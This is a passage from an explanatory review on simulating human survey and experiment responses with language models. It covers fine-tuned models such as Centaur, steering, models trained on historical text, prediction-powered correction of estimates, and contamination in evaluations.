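On new topics, fine-tuning reduced the distance from the human distributions by 32% to 46% compared with the best prompt. The improvement was similar on questions from the General Social Survey and for groups absent from the training data, such as certain age groups. For Llama 3 70B, the distance on new topics fell from 0.138 to 0.094. Much of the error remained, since two samples of real people differed by about 0.031.

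A model tuned on opinion surveys may fail on other surveys. In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025) took models tuned on SubPOP, a dataset of opinion survey responses, and tested them on two Pew questions and a dietary survey. The models' estimates were off by 45% and 33% on the Pew questions and by 181% on daily energy intake.

Centaur, one of the models tested on SimBench, applies the same idea to behaviour in experiments. Its training data, Psych-101, contains 10.7 million choices by more than 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Later models use other kinds of data, including behavioural science literature (Be.FM), social science surveys (Socrates) and social media posts (HumanLLM).

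Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained fourteen smaller models on Psych-101 and tested them on new participants in the same experiments and on 18 experiments that were not in the training data. The table gives the typical probability a model assigned to the choice a person made (a geometric mean, converted from the published scores). The two tests involve different choices, so only figures in the same column are comparable.

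| | New participants, same experiments | New experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Eight main fine-tuned models | 58% to 60% | 36% to 45% |
| Best model without fine-tuning | 52% | 42% |

All fourteen fine-tuned models beat the best untuned model on new participants, but only three did on new experiments. A 0.6-billion-parameter model with enough trainable parameters matched a reproduction of Centaur on new participants, so that test is a poor measure of how well a model will generalise.

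The fine-tuned models used details of the task as well as patterns in a person's earlier choices, at least in familiar experiments. When Oh and Gobet replaced the content of the stimuli and feedback with generic placeholders, the models lost 75.7% of their gain from fine-tuning.

Centaur has a mixed record on new tasks. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) reports that Centaur's fine-tuning improved the match with human behaviour on tasks outside its training set, with an average effect of 0.28 standard deviations. But when Gao and colleagues gave it the 11–20 game, its choices varied widely without matching the human distribution. The best way to get answers from Centaur also differs from the best way for ordinary models. In *BehaviorBench* (2026), Centaur ranked second at matching the human distribution when its individual answers were combined, but last when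 it was asked to state the percentages.

Fine-tuning can restore variety without making individuals more accurate. In one comparison by Ahn and colleagues, fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier answers raised the spread of its predictions from 63% to 93% of the human spread. But the predictions captured less than half as much of what was distinctive about each person's answers to particular questions, a loss that checking the spread alone would have missed.

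### Base models and steering

Using a model's base version, where one is available, avoids the effects of alignment training and gives better predictions in multi-round games. It doesn't reduce contamination, because the base model was trained on the same published experiments as the aligned one.

Steering changes a model's internal activity while it generates an answer. The researcher compares the activity produced by two kinds of text, such as liberal and conservative statements, and adds part of the difference to the model's activity. Krsteski and colleagues list steering among the methods for simulating survey respondents but do not test it. It might help where alignment training prevents a model from following a persona. It requires access to the model's internals, which most commercial developers don't provide. Researchers also need human data to decide how strongly to steer. Steering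 every simulated participant by the same amount would shift the average answer but would not by itself restore the differences between people.

### Models trained only on earlier text

Telling a modern model to ignore later events is unreliable. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports that it is especially unreliable when a question involves those events only indirectly. *TimeCapsule* (2026) reports that modern models asked to speak as Victorians imitate the style of the period but keep present-day assumptions.

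Some researchers train models from scratch on text published before a chosen date. TimeCapsule is trained on British texts from 1800 to 1875, including parliamentary records. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) introduces TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters whose training text stops at 1913. Talkie has 13 billion parameters and is trained on English text from before 1930.

The main drawback of training only on older text is that there is less of it. Talkie trained on 260 billion tokens, less than 2% of the 15 trillion used for Llama 3. Modern knowledge can also get in by accident. Talkie's developers avoided using modern AI systems to read scanned pages, because these can insert present-day facts. TypewriterLM's instruction data takes every response from a document written before the cutoff. To check for leaks, TypewriterLM's developers measured how probable the model rated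 descriptions of events from different years. Historical models gave lower probabilities to events after their cutoff, while Llama 3.1 8B showed little change over time.

These models can still be biased, because published text overrepresents people who had the means to publish. TimeCapsule reproduces the period's prejudices about empire and gender. Those prejudices belong in a faithful simulation of the period but would be a fault in a simulation of people today.

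Training dates could also help measure contamination. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which presents a similar project for Polish, describes ChronoGPT, a series with one model for each year from 1999 to 2024. A researcher could run the same experiment on the models from just before and just after its results were published. A sudden shift towards the published results would suggest recall, particularly if answers to unpublished experiments did not shift in the same way.

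### Correcting an estimate with a human sample

Instead of trying to remove a model's bias, a researcher can measure it in a small sample of people and subtract it. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. It needs n people who have answered the question, and a much larger file of N people about whom the researcher has only background details, such as age and education. The model predicts an answer f for everyone in both groups. If Y is a person's real answer, Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, estimate the population average as

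(average of f over the N people) + (average of Y − f over the n people)

Suppose a model predicts that 70% of the people in the large file support a policy. It predicts 68% support among 200 survey respondents, but only 52% of them say they support it. The prediction for the respondents is 16 points too high, so the corrected estimate for the large file is 70 − 16 = 54%. This is 2 points higher than the survey result because the model predicted 2 points less support among the respondents than in the large file, which suggests that the sample contained too few likely supporters.

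The correction removes the model's bias, whatever its source, including memorised results and alignment training, because the formula adds the model's average prediction for one group and subtracts it for the other. This works only if both groups represent the same population, after weighting if necessary, their background details have the same meaning, and the model has not learned from the n answers. The correction doesn't fix bias caused by some kinds of people refusing to take part in the survey.

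The variance of the corrected estimate is

Var(f) / N + Var(Y − f) / n

The first term is tiny when N is large. The estimate is then more precise than the survey alone if the model's errors vary less than people's answers do. If well-scaled predictions explain a share R² of the variation in answers, combining them with n interviews gives the same precision as n / (1 − R²) interviews alone. With an R² of 0.10, 1,000 interviews give the precision of about 1,111.

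Poorly scaled predictions can make the estimate less precise. Suppose a model identifies the differences between groups correctly but doubles their size. Its errors then vary as much as the answers, so the correction does not improve precision, and any greater exaggeration reduces it. Krsteski and colleagues therefore multiply f by a weight λ, usually between 0 and 1, in both parts of the formula, and choose λ to minimise the estimated variance. With λ = 0.25, the estimate in the example would be 52.5%, closer to the survey's 52%.

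They tested the correction on the two Pew questions and the dietary survey, with 100 human answers to each. Four ways of simulating the answers had average errors of 35% to 86% before correction and 3% to 5% afterwards. Most of that improvement came from the human answers, which would have given an unbiased estimate without a model. On average, the models increased the effective sample size by only 1% to 7%, the equivalent of one to seven extra people. With λ fixed at 1, the estimates were much less precise than those from the human answers alone.

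Wei and Zhu found similarly small gains on 83 questions about opinions and health. The best language models increased the effective sample size by about 3%, compared with 7% to 12% for ordinary statistical models trained on earlier surveys or on other respondents' answers. Language models may be more useful for questions with no earlier data. On a question about general health, GPT-5-mini predicted answers about as well as a statistical model trained on data from 1,000 people.

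Bang and colleagues obtain larger gains by accepting some bias. They treat a prediction as if it came from r extra respondents, where r is the number of respondents the model's predictions were as informative as on similar past questions. Fifty interviews combined with predictions from Claude Fable 5.2 were as informative as 81 interviews. The method depends on the model being about as accurate on the new question as on the old ones, and it helps less in larger surveys, since 31 extra respondents would add only 3% to a sample of 1,000.

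A correction for the whole population can make a subgroup's estimate worse. If a model's estimate is 10 points too high for men and right for women, an average correction of 5 points leaves the estimate 5 points too high for men and 5 points too low for women. In the dietary survey, correction reduced the error for six of the seven groups that Krsteski and colleagues examined, but raised it from 4.6% to 7.3% for women.

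The method also changes only the estimate, so it would not make a simulated debate more realistic. To correct an estimate of a group outcome, such as whether a town reaches agreement, a researcher would need a sample of real groups.

### Contamination from fine-tuning

Fine-tuning and correction both need human answers, but a researcher can't use one person's answer for both, because the model would appear more accurate for people in its training data than for others. With 1,000 answers from the dietary survey, Krsteski and colleagues got the smallest error by using 200 for fine-tuning and 800 for correction.

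Evaluating a fine-tuned model carries the same risk, because researchers contaminate the test themselves if they train the model on a published experiment and then simulate that experiment. This probably happened with GPT-4o in the 11–20 game. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues for this reason that judging a model such as Centaur requires carefully examining its training data.

Holding back a whole survey, as Suh and colleagues did, is a stronger test than holding back some of the participants, which wouldn't expose this kind of copying. Even then, different surveys can ask similar questions, and the base model's training data may already include the published results.

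A convincing test would use a new experiment in which copying the training data gives the wrong answer. In the 11–20 game, for example, a researcher could cut the bonus from 20 shekels to 2. A player who asks for 17 would then get at most 19, less than the 20 they could get for certain by asking for 20, so few people should choose 17. A model that had only copied the old distribution would still often choose 17. The researcher should finish training the model before collecting the new human answers.

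*Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* provides a suitable score for comparing the simulation with new participants:

S = 100 × (D_reference − D) / (D_reference − D_human)

D is the average Wasserstein distance between the simulated and human answers, D_reference is the distance for an uninformed prediction, and D_human is the distance expected between two human samples. If these are 0.8, 2.0 and 0.4, the simulation scores 75. A score of 100 means the simulation is about as close to the human data as another human sample would be.

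The researcher should also score the untuned model and a prediction that repeats the old distribution. If the fine-tuned model can't beat both, the test gives no evidence that it learned anything useful beyond the published answers.
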